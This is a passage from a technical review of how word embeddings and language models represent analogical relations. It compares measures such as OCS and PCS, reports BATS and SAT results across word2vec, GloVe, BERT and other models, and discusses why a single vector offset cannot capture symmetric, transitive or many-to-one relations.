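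The pairing consistency score, or PCS, controls for this gap by shuffling. The tester keeps the first words of a relation in place and deals out the second words at random, avoiding the true pairs. The 50 pairs of a BATS relation yield 1,225 cosines between true offsets, and each shuffled list yields as many again. The tester then calculates the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen cosine from the true list is higher than one from the shuffled list. Fournier and colleagues averaged it over 50 shuffled lists:

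PCS = (1/50) × Σ_s AUC(true cosines, cosines of shuffled list s).

A PCS of 1 means every true cosine is higher than every shuffled one, and 0.5 means the pairing makes no difference. In the invented vectors, the offsets of man:woman and king:queen have a cosine of 0.98. The only possible shuffle gives man:queen and king:woman, whose offsets have a cosine of −0.71.

PCS depends only on which cosines are higher, not on how much higher they are. PCS would be 1 in the example with countries on a grid, although swapping the capitals lowered the cosine by only 0.02. It can also be too low for relations in which a word has many partners. Shuffling robin:beak and eagle:wing produces robin:wing and eagle:beak, which are also correct pairs, so a PCS near 0.5 for parts of birds wouldn't show that the vectors lack the relation.

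### Almost at right angles, but not by chance

The table shows results for the Google News vectors, averaged over the ten relations in each BATS group. The mismatched lists pair the first words of one relation with the second words of a relation from another group, for example singular nouns with capital cities.

| BATS group | OCS, true pairs | OCS, shuffled pairs | OCS, mismatched lists | PCS, true pairs |
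|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.175 | 0.851 |
| Word formation | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.173 | 0.679 |
| Facts about the world | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.223 | 0.559 |
| Dictionary relations | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.134 | 0.539 |

A cosine of 0.295 corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees, and one of 0.031 to 88 degrees. As Fournier and Dunbar wrote a year later in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, the offsets are closer to perpendicular than to parallel. These angles alone don't refute the original claim, because unrelated directions in 300 dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, with cosines typically within about 0.06 of zero. Pairs of random words had an OCS of 0.000. By comparison, the inflection offsets agree strongly.

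Zero is too low a baseline for the OCS, however. In three of the four groups, the meaningless mismatched lists had a higher OCS than the real relations. When the researchers replaced the first words of the world-knowledge relations with random words, the OCS was still 0.204, because the second words lay together in one region. Shuffling the true pairs in these relations lowered the OCS only from 0.198 to 0.170, so most of the concentration comes from the classes of words and little from which capital belongs to which country.

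The PCS figures are better evidence that embeddings encode relations. For inflection, a true cosine is higher than a shuffled one 85% of the time. For dictionary relations such as synonyms, the figure is 54%, barely above chance. On lists that the researchers had already shuffled, PCS was 0.500. PCS still has some of the old problem, though, since relations whose partners lie close together also tended to score higher.

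Changing the measure also changes which embedding looks best. Fournier and colleagues scored six embeddings with both PCS and the standard accuracy measure, which applies the exclusion rule. Besides running text, dict2vec uses dictionaries and Numberbatch uses ConceptNet, a graph of general knowledge. The last two rows are the static input vectors of the language models BERT (2018) and GPT-2 (2019). Each cell gives accuracy, then PCS.

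| Embedding | Inflection | Word formation | Facts about the world | Dictionary relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.6%, 0.851 | 15.8%, 0.679 | 19.8%, 0.559 | 6.3%, 0.539 |
| GloVe | 64.5%, 0.860 | 16.7%, 0.710 | 28.1%, 0.623 | 8.0%, 0.550 |
| dict2vec | 50.3%, 0.700 | 12.7%, 0.630 | 16.2%, 0.628 | 3.0%, 0.534 |
| Numberbatch | 36.0%, 0.924 | 6.0%, 0.805 | 5.6%, 0.674 | 0.4%, 0.552 |
| BERT | 56.8%, 0.821 | 28.8%, 0.632 | 4.1%, 0.569 | 0.2%, 0.517 |
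| GPT-2 | 11.9%, 0.651 | 35.9%, 0.732 | 1.4%, 0.513 | 0.3%, 0.508 |

Numberbatch has the highest PCS in every group and some of the lowest accuracies. Word2vec and GloVe have higher accuracy on facts about the world than on word formation, but lower PCS. Fournier and colleagues think the higher accuracy on facts is probably a by-product of the gap between classes. They add that Numberbatch's lead in PCS fits its makers' own evaluations, which is some support for PCS but not an independent check. Word2vec is still a better choice than Numberbatch for finding missing words by adding offsets, because PCS doesn't measure whether the right word comes first.

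Ri and colleagues applied both ideas to embeddings they trained on a 2023 copy of Wikipedia. PCS was 0.675 for skip-gram, 0.667 for GloVe and 0.677 for a new method that pulls co-occurring words together and pushes others apart. Instead of OCS, they reported the average cosine between each offset and the relation's mean direction, which was 0.433 for skip-gram, 0.423 for GloVe and 0.469 for the new method. The new method therefore clustered offsets more tightly around the mean direction but hardly raised PCS. These averages are higher than OCS values because each offset contributes to the mean it is compared with. Fournier and colleagues showed that the average equals √(1/N + OCS × (N − 1)/N), where N is the number of offsets. With 50 offsets, an OCS of zero gives an average of 0.14, and an OCS of 0.295 gives 0.56.

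### Sorting offsets by relation

If offsets encode relations, a program should be able to sort word pairs by relation using only their offsets. Vylomova, Rimell and colleagues (2015), in *Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read*, tested this on 12,458 pairs from 15 relations. They first clustered the offsets without using the relation labels, then scored the clusters by V-measure, which is 1 if every cluster holds a single relation and every relation falls into a single cluster. Word2vec vectors scored about 0.36, GloVe about 0.31 and two older embeddings about 0.21.

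Results varied much more between relations than between embeddings. With word2vec, one cluster held about 90% of the third-person verb pairs such as accept:accepts. Most of the errors involved words with two uses, such as study:studies, which can also be nouns. Part-whole pairs split by topic into weapons, dwellings, vehicles and so on. Collective-noun pairs such as army:ants landed in a large mixed cluster of pairs whose second word was an animal, so the clustering reflected the meaning of that word more than the relation.

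Vylomova and colleagues then trained a classifier on labelled offsets from nine of the relations. Its F-score, which combines precision (the share of its positive decisions that are right) with recall (the share of true cases it finds), averaged 0.97. This doesn't show that the classifier learned which words pair up, because it was linear. Its output for an offset b − a was w · b − w · a plus a constant, where w is a list of learned weights. Each word contributes separately, so shuffling the second words of a relation leaves the average output unchanged. A linear classifier can learn that a relation joins singular nouns to plural nouns, but it can't learn that *year* goes with *years* and not with *cars*.

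The weakness appeared when the researchers added as many random word pairs to the test data as there were real ones. They trained a separate classifier for each relation, of a type that can draw curved boundaries. The classifier for present and past tense accepted turn:took, and the one for third-person and past forms accepted works:started. Both pairs have the right grammatical forms, but the two words in each come from different verbs. For part-whole pairs, precision was 0.13, meaning about seven of every eight pairs the classifier accepted were wrong, including series:radio.

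The remedy was to add wrong pairs to the training data. The random pairs stayed in the test data, and training used two other kinds of wrong pair, true pairs in reverse order and pairs whose second word came from elsewhere in the same relation. Precision for part-whole pairs rose from 0.13 to 0.95, while recall fell from 0.96 to 0.84. Recall fell further for some other relations, from 0.74 to 0.41 for collective nouns and from 0.29 to 0.13 for verbs with the prefix *re-*.

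Part of this success can come from memorising words. A classifier that has seen animal:cat and animal:dog may accept any pair that starts with *animal*. Vylomova and colleagues therefore repeated the test with no words shared between training and test data. As they added random pairs to the test data, up to five times the number of real ones, the ordinary classifier's precision fell quickly. The classifier trained with negative examples lost only a little precision, but it missed many more true pairs. These results show that offsets carry enough information to separate related words from unrelated ones, but not that the offsets are parallel. A curved boundary can enclose offsets pointing in several directions, and the test data included no shuffled pairs.

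### Directions in language models

Interest in the question has revived because many researchers now assume that language models represent concepts as directions. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 447 papers from 2025 that mentioned this hypothesis by name, compared with 11 from 2023. In one influential method, Park and colleagues take the average offset of a list of word pairs as the direction of a concept. They also reported that directions for independent concepts, such as gender and language, are at right angles. The survey notes that others weakened this evidence by pointing out that random directions in high-dimensional spaces are nearly at right angles too. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about directions is testable only if it specifies the model, the layer, the concept and the data.

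Proietti and Lenci (2025), in *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs*, adapted the method to 1,742 part-whole pairs in Llama 2, a language model from 2023. They compared each pair's offset with the average offset of all the other pairs, so that a pair's own offset would not inflate its score. In the model's input embeddings, 72% of the pairs had a positive dot product with that average, but only 10% scored higher than the highest-scoring random pair.

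They then computed separate directions for the parts of vehicles, mammals, buildings and birds. Offsets had an average dot product of 32 to 44 with the direction of their own class and −2 to 9 with those of the other classes, where random pairs average 0. The model therefore seems to have directions for parts of birds and parts of vehicles but none for parts in general, which fits the topical clusters that Vylomova and colleagues found. However, the control used random pairs, not shuffled ones. Shuffled bird pairs would on average score about as high as true ones, because an offset's dot product with a fixed direction is the difference between the two words' separate dot products with it.

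Other recent measures differ mainly in what they compare the offsets with. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) tracks the similarity between an offset and the vector that a small model learns for the relation, and finds that this similarity rises during training. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) compares a parallelism score with a baseline that scrambles the vectors' dimensions separately for each experimental condition. Scrambling also removes any general gap between two groups, so a score above this baseline is closer in meaning to a positive OCS than to a high PCS.

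Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d] - [t] + [p]*, applied PCS to models trained on recorded speech, where [b] differs from [p] as [d] differs from [t], by whether the vocal cords vibrate. Their main test was a variant of the usual arithmetic in which the computed vector had to be closer to the target sound than other sounds are, though not as close as another recording of the same sound. On English recordings, two of the three models did best in their last layer, with 94% and 92% of analogies passing. PCS typically peaked in the middle layers, and Choi and colleagues do not explain why the two measures differ. They kept the arithmetic test as their main one partly because there are so few speech sounds. PCS needs several pairs with the same relation to shuffle, and only 36 of their 236 English sets of four sounds were usable for it.

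## Which relations the method solves and which it fails

On BATS, the offset method finds most capitals and plurals but almost never finds animal shelters or the parts or kinds of things. When Gladkova and colleagues tested it, it answered 28.5% of the questions correctly with GloVe and 22.1% with SVD vectors, which they made by compressing a table of word counts using singular value decomposition. Accuracy on individual relations ranged from zero to almost 80%, so neither average describes the results well. Mostly the same relations were easy for both sets of vectors.

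The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of the SVD vectors with a window of three words on either side. Each cell gives an example of one relation, and the easiest relations are at the top.

| Inflection | Word formation | Facts about the world | Dictionary relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| student:students 71 | create:recreate 24 | Athens:Greece 77 | up:down 33 |
| follow:following 71 | usual:usually 18 | Bolivia:Spanish 28 | clean:dirty 19 |
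| strong:stronger 61 | able:unable 13 | actor:actress 25 | sofa:couch 16 |
| strong:strongest 57 | same:sameness 13 | York:Yorkshire 18 | cry:scream 12 |
| wife:wives 50 | argue:argument 12 | blood:red 18 | cat:feline 10 |
| follow:follows 37 | continue:continuation 10 | Lincoln:president 15 | color:white 8 |
| follow:followed 32 | used:overused 8 | Lincoln:American 10 | sea:water 5 |
| following:followed 30 | allow:allowable 4 | dog:bark 3 | plum:fruit 4 |
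| follows:followed 25 | provide:provider 2 | cat:kitten 2 | car:engine 3 |
| following:follows 20 | life:lifeless 0 | fox:den 0 | player:team 0 |

The columns average about 45%, 10%, 20% and 11%. Capitals hold up the average for facts, which would be 13% without them.

The low scores for word formation surprised Gladkova and colleagues. Skip-gram, GloVe and SVD learn only from a word's neighbours, not its spelling. A prefix or suffix therefore helps only if it changes the neighbours in the same way each time, even if able:unable looks as regular to a reader as strong:stronger. Comparatives probably have consistent neighbours because *than* often follows them. Nouns in *-er* are probably less consistent, since a provider is usually a company and a baker is a person.

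Accuracy varies widely between verb forms, even though the questions reuse similar verbs. The program gets from *follow* to *following* 71% of the time but from *following* to *follows* only 20%. The forms of a verb have similar vectors, so the program can find the right verb but return the wrong form.

Training settings also matter, and a change that helps one relation can hurt another. Almost all 40 relations did best with a window of two to four words, which contradicts the common belief that wide windows suit relations of meaning. Widening the window from two words to four lowered the score on nationality questions (Lincoln:American) from 19% to 3% but raised the score on city and county questions from 11% to 18%. Longer vectors helped about half the relations, but 14 of them peaked between 200 and 1,100 dimensions and then got worse.

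### Synonyms, opposites and kinds in two languages

Köper, Scheible and Schulte im Walde (2015), in *Multilingual Reliability and “Semantic” Structure of Continuous Word Spaces*, found a similar divide in English and German. They trained CBOW vectors on about 7.9 billion words of web text in each language and answered the questions with 3CosMul. On 13 of the Google categories, the English vectors' scores ranged from 19.5% for currencies to 95.4% for comparatives.

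They then built harder questions from synonyms, opposites and broader terms that crowd workers supplied, keeping only pairs that at least four of ten workers gave. For English they added pairs from BLESS, an existing collection of related words. The table shows how often the right answer came first and how often it was in the first ten.

| Relation | English, first | English, top ten | German, first | German, top ten |
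|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites, adjectives | 11.6% | 25.5% | 4.2% | 14.4% |
| Opposites, verbs | 1.3% | 7.7% | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| Opposites, nouns | 0.4% | 3.9% | 5.0% | 17.5% |
| Synonyms, nouns | 4.3% | 29.1% | 5.9% | 27.3% |
| Kind-of, nouns | 0.8% | 7.9% | 1.1% | 4.9% |
| Kind-of, BLESS | 1.0% | 4.6% | | |
| Part-whole, BLESS | 0.0% | 0.6% | | |

This study's summary table gives the English vectors an accuracy of 19.3% on the crowd workers' questions. That can't be right, since no single type of question has an accuracy above 11.6%. The 19.3% is probably a top-ten figure.

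Some of the questions are hard for people too, such as screech:whisper::ink:?, which asks for an opposite and expects *erase*. But the typical errors show a more general weakness, in which the program chose a word closely related to the third word but with the wrong relation to it. For manual:automatic::unknown:?, it answered *undetermined* instead of *known*, and when a German question asked what kind of thing a chair is, it answered *Holzstuhl* (wooden chair).

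German was harder mainly where it has more word forms. English *faster* corresponds to *schneller*, *schnellere*, *schnelleren* and others. Accuracy on superlatives fell from 94.8% in English to 37.9% in German. On nationalities it fell from 85.5% to 40.3%, but rose to 85.1% when Köper and colleagues reduced every German word to its dictionary form before training, so the extra word forms had hidden that relation. Reducing words to their dictionary forms did little for synonyms and opposites.

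### What one offset cannot represent

For some relations, no single offset r can make a + r = b hold exactly for every word pair (a, b).

Many cities share a state. If Sacramento + r = California and Los Angeles + r = California, then Sacramento and Los Angeles have the same vector. The same thing happens when one word has several partners. If car + r = engine and car + r = wheel, then engine and wheel have the same vector.

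If *down* is the opposite of *up*, then *up* is also the opposite of *down*. If the same offset r represents the relation in both directions, then up + r = down and down + r = up. Then up + 2r = up, so r = 0 and *up* and *down* have the same vector.

Kind-of relations are transitive. A robin is a bird and a bird is an animal, so a robin is an animal. If adding the same vector r always represented this relation exactly, then robin + r = bird, bird + r = animal and robin + r = animal. The first and third equations make *bird* and *animal* equal, so the second gives r = 0.

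These arguments come mostly from work on knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts such as "Sacramento is in California". TransE learns vectors for the items and relations in such a database, and training pushes a + r towards b. *Toward Understanding The Effect Of Loss function* (2019) lists the symmetric case among six limitations of such models. *Runtime Performances Benchmark for Knowledge Graph Embedding Methods* (2020) reports that TransE gives very similar vectors to all the partners of one item, even when they are entirely different things. *Antonym-Synonym Classification Based on New Sub-space Embeddings* (2019) applies the argument to synonyms and opposites. Synonymy is both symmetric and transitive, and a fixed offset fails for both reasons.

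Unlike TransE, word embeddings are not trained to make a + r equal b, so *up* and *down* keep separate vectors, and the offset from *up* to *down* is the opposite of the offset from *down* to *up*. The algebra therefore predicts inconsistent offsets for these relations, which fits the PCS of only 0.54 that Fournier and colleagues found for dictionary relations in word2vec.

The algebra assumes that offsets have equal length. If *robin*, *bird* and *animal* lie at equal steps along a line, all three offsets point the same way, but the one from *robin* to *animal* is longer. A kind-of relation could therefore have a consistent direction. Opposites can't have one, because the offset from *up* to *down* always points the opposite way from the offset from *down* to *up*. However, a word list may contain each pair in only one order. BATS has clean:dirty but not dirty:clean, and if most pairs put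 the favourable word first, the list tests a one-way relation from favourable to unfavourable, which can have an offset.

A fixed offset also can't distinguish between two relations that hold for the same pair of words, whatever the shape of those relations. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation* (2022) points out that a kitten is both the young of a cat and smaller than a cat, but there is only one offset between the two words. A program therefore can't tell from the pair kitten:cat which relation the questioner means.

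A more flexible model removes some of these limits. Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026), in *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, looked for two matrices L and R for each relation, such that La + Rb is zero for related pairs and not for others. (A matrix is a grid of numbers that turns one vector into another.) Los Angeles and Sacramento can now share California, because L can discard whatever distinguishes the cities. But relations with overlapping partners still fail. Bananas can be yellow or green, and lemons are yellow. If the equation holds for banana:yellow, banana:green and lemon:yellow, then

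L·lemon = −R·yellow = L·banana = −R·green,

so it also holds for lemon:green.

Nedumpozhimana and colleagues extended BATS to about 100 words per relation and measured the error of the best-fitting matrices. For GloVe, the average error was 0 for inflection and word formation, 0.47 for facts and 0.92 for dictionary relations. Two language models, RoBERTa and ModernBERT, gave similar figures. Part-whole pairs, which overlap a great deal, had an error of 1.30, and opposites like up:down, which overlap less, had 0.33, which fits the algebra. The zeros are weaker evidence about the embeddings, because the researchers measured the error on the same pairs they had fitted. No word-formation relation had more than 202 pairs, while each GloVe pair supplies 600 numbers. With so few pairs, perfect matrices exist for almost any list of one-to-one pairs, even if the vectors are random.

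### Why a rough offset is often enough

No single vector offset can lead exactly from every city to its state, yet Köper and colleagues got 67.5% of the city-state questions right with their vectors. This is possible because the computed vector only has to be closer to the correct answer's vector than to any other word's.

To see how much error this allows, write each city as its state minus a typical offset r plus a deviation e of its own. For Chicago:Illinois::Sacramento:?, the computed point is

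Illinois − Chicago + Sacramento = California + e(Sacramento) − e(Chicago).

The predicted point misses California by the difference between the two deviations. If that miss is shorter than half the distance from California to its nearest rival, California is certainly the closest word. For vectors of length 1, a nearest rival with a cosine of 0.5 to California is at distance 1, so any miss shorter than 0.5 still gives California. The deviations can therefore differ a good deal without changing the answer.

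The same miss causes more wrong answers in Linzen's reversed questions, where the competing words are other cities in the same state and probably lie much closer to the correct answer.

The method can also solve symmetric relations without a shared offset. If a relation's offsets have no common direction, adding one to c moves the point somewhere arbitrary, and the method often returns a near neighbour of c. Opposites like *up* and *down* occur in similar contexts and are often near neighbours, which is probably why they are the easiest dictionary relation in BATS. Parts and wholes also lack a shared offset, but they tend to be further apart, so a near neighbour of c is less likely to be the right answer.

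### Ambiguous words, rare words and strict answers

Some of the failures may come from ambiguous words rather than from geometry, since all of a word's senses share one vector. When Drozd and colleagues tested the relation between a member and its group, they got *ambition* for lion:pride::bird:? and *killing* for crow:murder::fish:?. Both answers relate to the other meanings of *pride* and *murder*, not to groups of animals.

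The answers that the offset method gave for four BATS relations, using SVD vectors, were sorted by hand. Such confusions made up 8.5% of the answers for members and groups, 1.7% for people and occupations, 0.9% for follow:follows and none for create:recreate. Wrong answers that were just close to an input word were far more common. Another form of an input word, such as *birds* for student:class::bird:?, made up 44% of the answers for groups and 43% for follow:follows. For occupations, 62% of the answers were words similar in meaning to an input word, often another person of the same profession. For example, the nearest neighbours of Bach are Haydn and Schubert, and the method often named a composer when the correct answer was *composer*.

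The count probably understates the effect of ambiguity, because a vector shared by several senses can also cause errors that don't look like confusions of senses. The grammatical relations in BATS also contain few ambiguous words. Still, there are too few visible confusions for ambiguity to be the main cause.

Word rarity may lower some scores, but it doesn't explain which relations the method solves and which it fails. Rare words appear less often in the training text, so their vectors are less reliable. Gladkova and colleagues thought this might explain the scores on four of the word-formation relations: life:lifeless, used:overused, same:sameness and create:recreate. But create:recreate has the best score in that group. Pairs like provide:provider scored 2% and pairs like actor:actress scored 25%, although the words in both relations are about equally frequent.

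The third possibility is that the test rejects good answers. Drozd and colleagues found few such cases among the answers they sorted. Acceptable answers missing from the list, such as *theorist* for Hegel, made up less than 2% of the offset method's answers on occupations and on groups. The dictionary relations still averaged about 11%, even though BATS accepts several answers where they exist.

Köper and colleagues found that for English noun synonyms, the expected answer came first 4.3% of the time but was in the top ten 29.1% of the time, so a test that accepts only one synonym makes the vectors look worse than they are. For part-whole pairs, the expected answer came first 0.0% of the time and was in the top ten only 0.6% of the time, so accepting more answers would hardly help.

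### Using another method on the same vectors

A low score with the offset method doesn't prove that the vectors lack a relation, because another method may still find it. If other methods also fail, the vectors more likely lack it.

Drozd and colleagues compared methods on BATS using three sets of vectors trained on the same text. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the offset method, then for 3CosAvg and LRCos, which learn a relation from many example pairs.

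| Group | SVD | GloVe | Skip-gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 44.0, 51.2, 65.2 | 59.9, 68.8, 74.6 | 61.0, 69.8, 87.2 |
| Word formation | 9.8, 13.0, 30.4 | 10.2, 11.2, 17.0 | 11.2, 15.2, 45.6 |
| Facts about the world | 18.5, 30.0, 39.3 | 31.5, 44.8, 40.6 | 26.5, 34.6, 43.6 |
| Dictionary relations | 10.1, 12.2, 18.0 | 10.9, 13.0, 16.8 | 9.1, 9.6, 15.4 |

With the offset method, all three sets of vectors score similarly badly on word formation. LRCos quadruples the score for skip-gram, so the offset method caused most of that failure. GloVe reaches only 17.0% with LRCos, which suggests that its vectors represent these relations less clearly.

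Averaging alone raises GloVe's score on facts about the world from 31.5% to 44.8%, which suggests that the oddities of single example pairs cause much of the problem. Every method stays below 20% on dictionary relations. Drozd and colleagues suggest that LRCos helps little with these because it needs the answers to form a coherent class. Words ending in *-ness* form one, but the answers to synonym questions include nouns, verbs and adjectives.

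The choice of method can also change which vectors score best. On the Google set, GloVe scores far higher than the SVD vectors with the offset method but slightly lower with LRCos (73.7% against 74.6%). In Russian, where nouns have many case endings, the change of method raised the SVD vectors' score on questions about case from 18.0% to 43.1%.

LRCos typically errs by returning a word of the right form from the wrong verb. For ask:asks::happen:?, it returned *realizes*. For create:recreate, 28% of its answers were only partly correct, usually because of this error, compared with 14% for the offset method. The margins between candidate answers are also often small. For Johnny Depp, LRCos gave *screenwriter* a score of 0.36 and *actor* 0.35.

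### Learned models of a relation

Offsets can also fail when the relation is clear and one-to-one, because the two classes of words vary in different ways. For example, wines differ in sweetness and acidity, while foods differ in whether they are meat or fish. Bouraoui, Jameel and Schockaert (2017), in *Probabilistic Relation Induction in Vector Space Embeddings*, argue that a program could learn which foods go with which wines, but not by adding a constant vector, because the wine and food regions of the embedding space aren't aligned.

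Bouraoui, Jameel and Schockaert (2018), in *Relation Induction in Word Embeddings Revisited*, tested two models on this idea. Their translation model keeps the offset but allows it to vary. It scores a pair c:d by multiplying three ratios:

[f(c | first words) / f(c)] × [f(d | second words) / f(d)] × [f(d − c | true pairs) / f(d − c | mismatched pairs)].

f is the density of a bell-shaped distribution, which is high for typical vectors and low for unusual ones. The first two ratios test whether c and d belong to the right classes. The last ratio tests whether their offset is more typical of true pairs than of mismatched ones, and gives most weight to the dimensions in which the true offsets vary least. If offsets carry no information about which words are paired, that ratio is close to 1 and the model relies on the classes. The regression model drops the offset and learns a matrix that predicts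 d from c.

The task was to rank word pairs rather than complete questions. Each true pair came with five wrong ones: the pair reversed, two with the wrong partner, one from another relation and one made of random words. The score is mean average precision, which is 1 if every true pair ranks above every wrong one. With five true pairs in a test, a random ranking would average about 0.25. A program that recognised the two classes perfectly but guessed the partners would average about 0.44. The table shows scores for skip-gram vectors trained on Google News.

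| BATS relation | Average offset | LRCos, adapted | Translation model | Regression model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| strong:strongest | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| create:recreate | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Capitals | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| dog:bark | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| blood:red | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| cat:feline | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| sofa:couch | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
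| up:down | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

Capitals are the easiest facts for the offset method to complete, but the average offset does no better than chance at recognising them. Madrid:Spain scores a cosine of 0.73 with the average offset for capitals, but horse:horses scores 0.84 and the reversed pair Spain:Madrid scores 0.68. Any two words that lie close together pass this test. Completion questions don't reveal the problem because the third word they supply already fits the relation.

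The scores for animal sounds and colours show that the vectors can encode a relation even when the offset method seldom finds it. *Semantic Vector Spaces for Broadening Consideration of Consequences* (2018) attributes failures on colour questions to the training text, arguing that the colours of things are too elementary for people to write down. That may be true of some objects, but a score of 0.79 would be hard to reach if the vectors held no information about the colours of things.

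The low scores for opposites and synonyms partly reflect how the test is scored. The test counts down:up as wrong, though the words are opposites in either order. A program that recognised opposites perfectly but couldn't tell their order would average only about 0.61, so a score of 0.50 is better than it looks.

Regression did badly on several relations mostly because it had too few examples. A translation can in principle be learned from one pair, but learning a matrix takes more pairs than the vectors have dimensions, and BATS has only 50 per relation. On a larger set with 2,825 part-whole pairs, regression scored 0.83, the translation model 0.67 and the average offset 0.49. With less than an eighth of those pairs, the translation model was ahead. Skip-gram vectors therefore do contain information about parts and wholes, but one example pair isn't enough to extract it. Some of the 0.83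 may still come from memorising words that recur in many pairs, a problem Vylomova and colleagues guarded against.

Matrices also do well inside language models. Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, put BATS pairs into prompts for GPT-J, a 2021 language model, and tried to predict the model's answer from its internal vector for the input word. A matrix alone reproduced the model's answer 90% of the time for 14 relations between word forms and 40% of the time for the other relations. Adding a vector raised these figures to 95% and 61%. An added vector without a matrix failed on word forms, the relations the offset method handles best in static embeddings. The two results don't conflict, because Xia and Kalita's vectors come from different layers of the model, so an offset would have to convert one layer's representation to the other's as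 well as express the relation.

For synonyms, the low analogy scores come more from the method and the question format than from the vectors. Köper and colleagues also tested their English vectors on 80 questions from TOEFL, an English exam for foreign students, that ask which of four options is a synonym of a given word. Choosing the option with the highest cosine similarity to the word got 96.2% right. On the synonym analogies, the same vectors ranked the expected noun first only 4.3% of the time. There the answer can be any word in the vocabulary, and opposites, narrower terms and other forms of c are as close to c as its synonyms.

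## Scores on exam questions and graded relations

Results on the synonym questions suggest that word vectors do much better when the answer has to come from a short list. Exam analogies also have a short list, but their writers chose wrong options that would mislead people, and many of the relations are more abstract than capital or plural. Ushio and colleagues measured how much difference this makes by using PairDirection, which compares the directions of offsets, on both exam questions and the Google and BATS pairs, which they had recast as four-option questions. They used vectors from word2vec, GloVe and fastText, a relative of skip-gram that also learns vectors for pieces of words.

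The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column is a control that ignores the question pair.

| Question set | Options | Chance | word2vec | GloVe | fastText | PMI control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, recast | 4 | 25.0 | 93.2 | 96.0 | 96.6 | 57.4 |
| BATS, recast | 4 | 25.0 | 63.8 | 68.7 | 72.0 | 42.7 |
| SAT, all 374 questions | 5 | 20.0 | 42.8 | 48.9 | 49.7 | 23.3 |
| UNIT 2 | 3 to 5 | 23.6 | 40.4 | 46.5 | 43.0 | 32.9 |
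| UNIT 4 | 3 to 5 | 24.2 | 39.6 | 39.8 | 40.7 | 39.1 |

All three sets of vectors score about 50 percentage points lower on the SAT questions than on the Google questions, and below the 57% estimated for the average college-bound student. FastText answers three more SAT questions correctly than GloVe, which is not a meaningful difference in a set this small.

The vectors did no better on UNIT 2, which is for schoolchildren, than on the SAT. In the two UNIT sets, accuracy generally fell as the level rose. Ushio and colleagues note that the hardest levels have more abstract relations, as in witness:testimony::generator:electricity, and rarer words, as in grouch:cantankerous::palace:ornate. The number of options also varies between levels, so the drop in accuracy reflects difficulty only roughly.

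Some of the easy questions have debatable answers, which partly explains the vectors' errors on them. In one fourth-grade question, the official match for beautiful:pretty is terrible:bad, but brave:valiant is also a pair of near-synonyms. In another question, the official match for sick:health is scared:courage, on the grounds that a sick person lacks health as a scared person lacks courage.

### Clues in the options

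The PMI control picks the option whose two words have the highest pointwise mutual information, a measure of how much more often they occur near each other than by chance. Ushio and colleagues computed it from Wikipedia with a window of ten words. The control doesn't use the question, but it scored 39.1% on UNIT 4, almost the same as the three sets of vectors.

The control can do this because some of the wrong options pair unrelated words. The options for sick:health include tall:intelligence and smart:energy, which can be ruled out without looking at sick:health. The two words of a correct option must have some clear relation, and related words tend to occur together. An accuracy of 40% on UNIT 4 is therefore poor evidence that offsets capture relations, although the vectors and the control may have answered different questions correctly.

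The trick barely works on the SAT, where the control scored 23.3%. Turney tried a similar strategy there, always choosing the option whose words occurred together most often, and scored 11.8%. That is about 44 correct answers, compared with 75 for random guessing, and the shortfall is too large to be bad luck. The SAT's writers seem to have made many wrong options out of words that go well together, to mislead students who chose by familiarity.

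Ushio and colleagues also tested how well a program can answer when it sees the question pair but only the first or only the second word of every option. They used BERT and RoBERTa, two language models trained to fill in missing words, because computing an offset requires both words.

| Question set | Chance | BERT: nothing, first word, second word hidden | RoBERTa: nothing, first word, second word hidden |
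|---|---|---|---|
| Google, recast | 25.0% | 88.8%, 72.0%, 64.2% | 93.6%, 60.6%, 55.8% |
| BATS, recast | 25.0% | 67.9%, 62.4%, 63.1% | 78.4%, 54.5%, 64.2% |
| UNIT 2 | 23.6% | 44.7%, 28.1%, 31.6% | 58.3%, 37.7%, 37.3% |

BERT lost only about five points on BATS when one word in every option was hidden. On the SAT, RoBERTa scored 38.6% with one word hidden and 53.4% with both shown. BERT's 28.1% on UNIT 2 is close enough to chance that it could be luck, but most of the other scores are too far from chance for that.

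With only one word of an option, there is no relation to compare with the question's, so the models must have used something else. Ushio and colleagues conclude that words in the right option tend to resemble the question's words more than words in the wrong options do. This is attributional similarity again, and it fits Turney's finding that matching similar words is enough to score 35% on the SAT.

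In the recast sets, the way the options were built explains part of the effect. If the question is Paris:France and the first word of each pair is hidden, the right option shows a country, as does Germany:Canada, while Rome:Oslo shows a city and Argentina:peso a currency. A program that recognised only kinds of word would be left with two options and get about half the questions right. BERT scored 72.0% on the Google questions, well above that, so the right options must stand out in some other way too.

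### Ranking examples of a relation

This kind of shortcut helps less on the graded questions of SemEval-2012. Crowd workers wrote nearly all the pairs in a list as examples of the same relation, so most pairs contain the right kinds of word. The program has to judge whether library:book is a better example of a collection than beach:sand.

Mikolov and colleagues tested the vectors from their recurrent network on the 69 test relations. The table gives the average rank correlation with the workers' scores and the agreement with their best and worst choices.

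| System | Rank correlation | Best and worst choices |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, 1,600 dimensions | 0.275 | 41.8% |
| Recurrent network, 80 dimensions | 0.211 | 38.9% |
| Best earlier system | 0.230 | 39.5% |
| Latent semantic analysis, 640 dimensions | 0.149 | 36.4% |
| Random guessing | about 0 | about 31% |

This score beat the best earlier system, a competition entry by Bryan Rink and Sanda Harabagiu that used patterns of words found in text. The result was surprising because nobody had tuned the network's vectors for the task.

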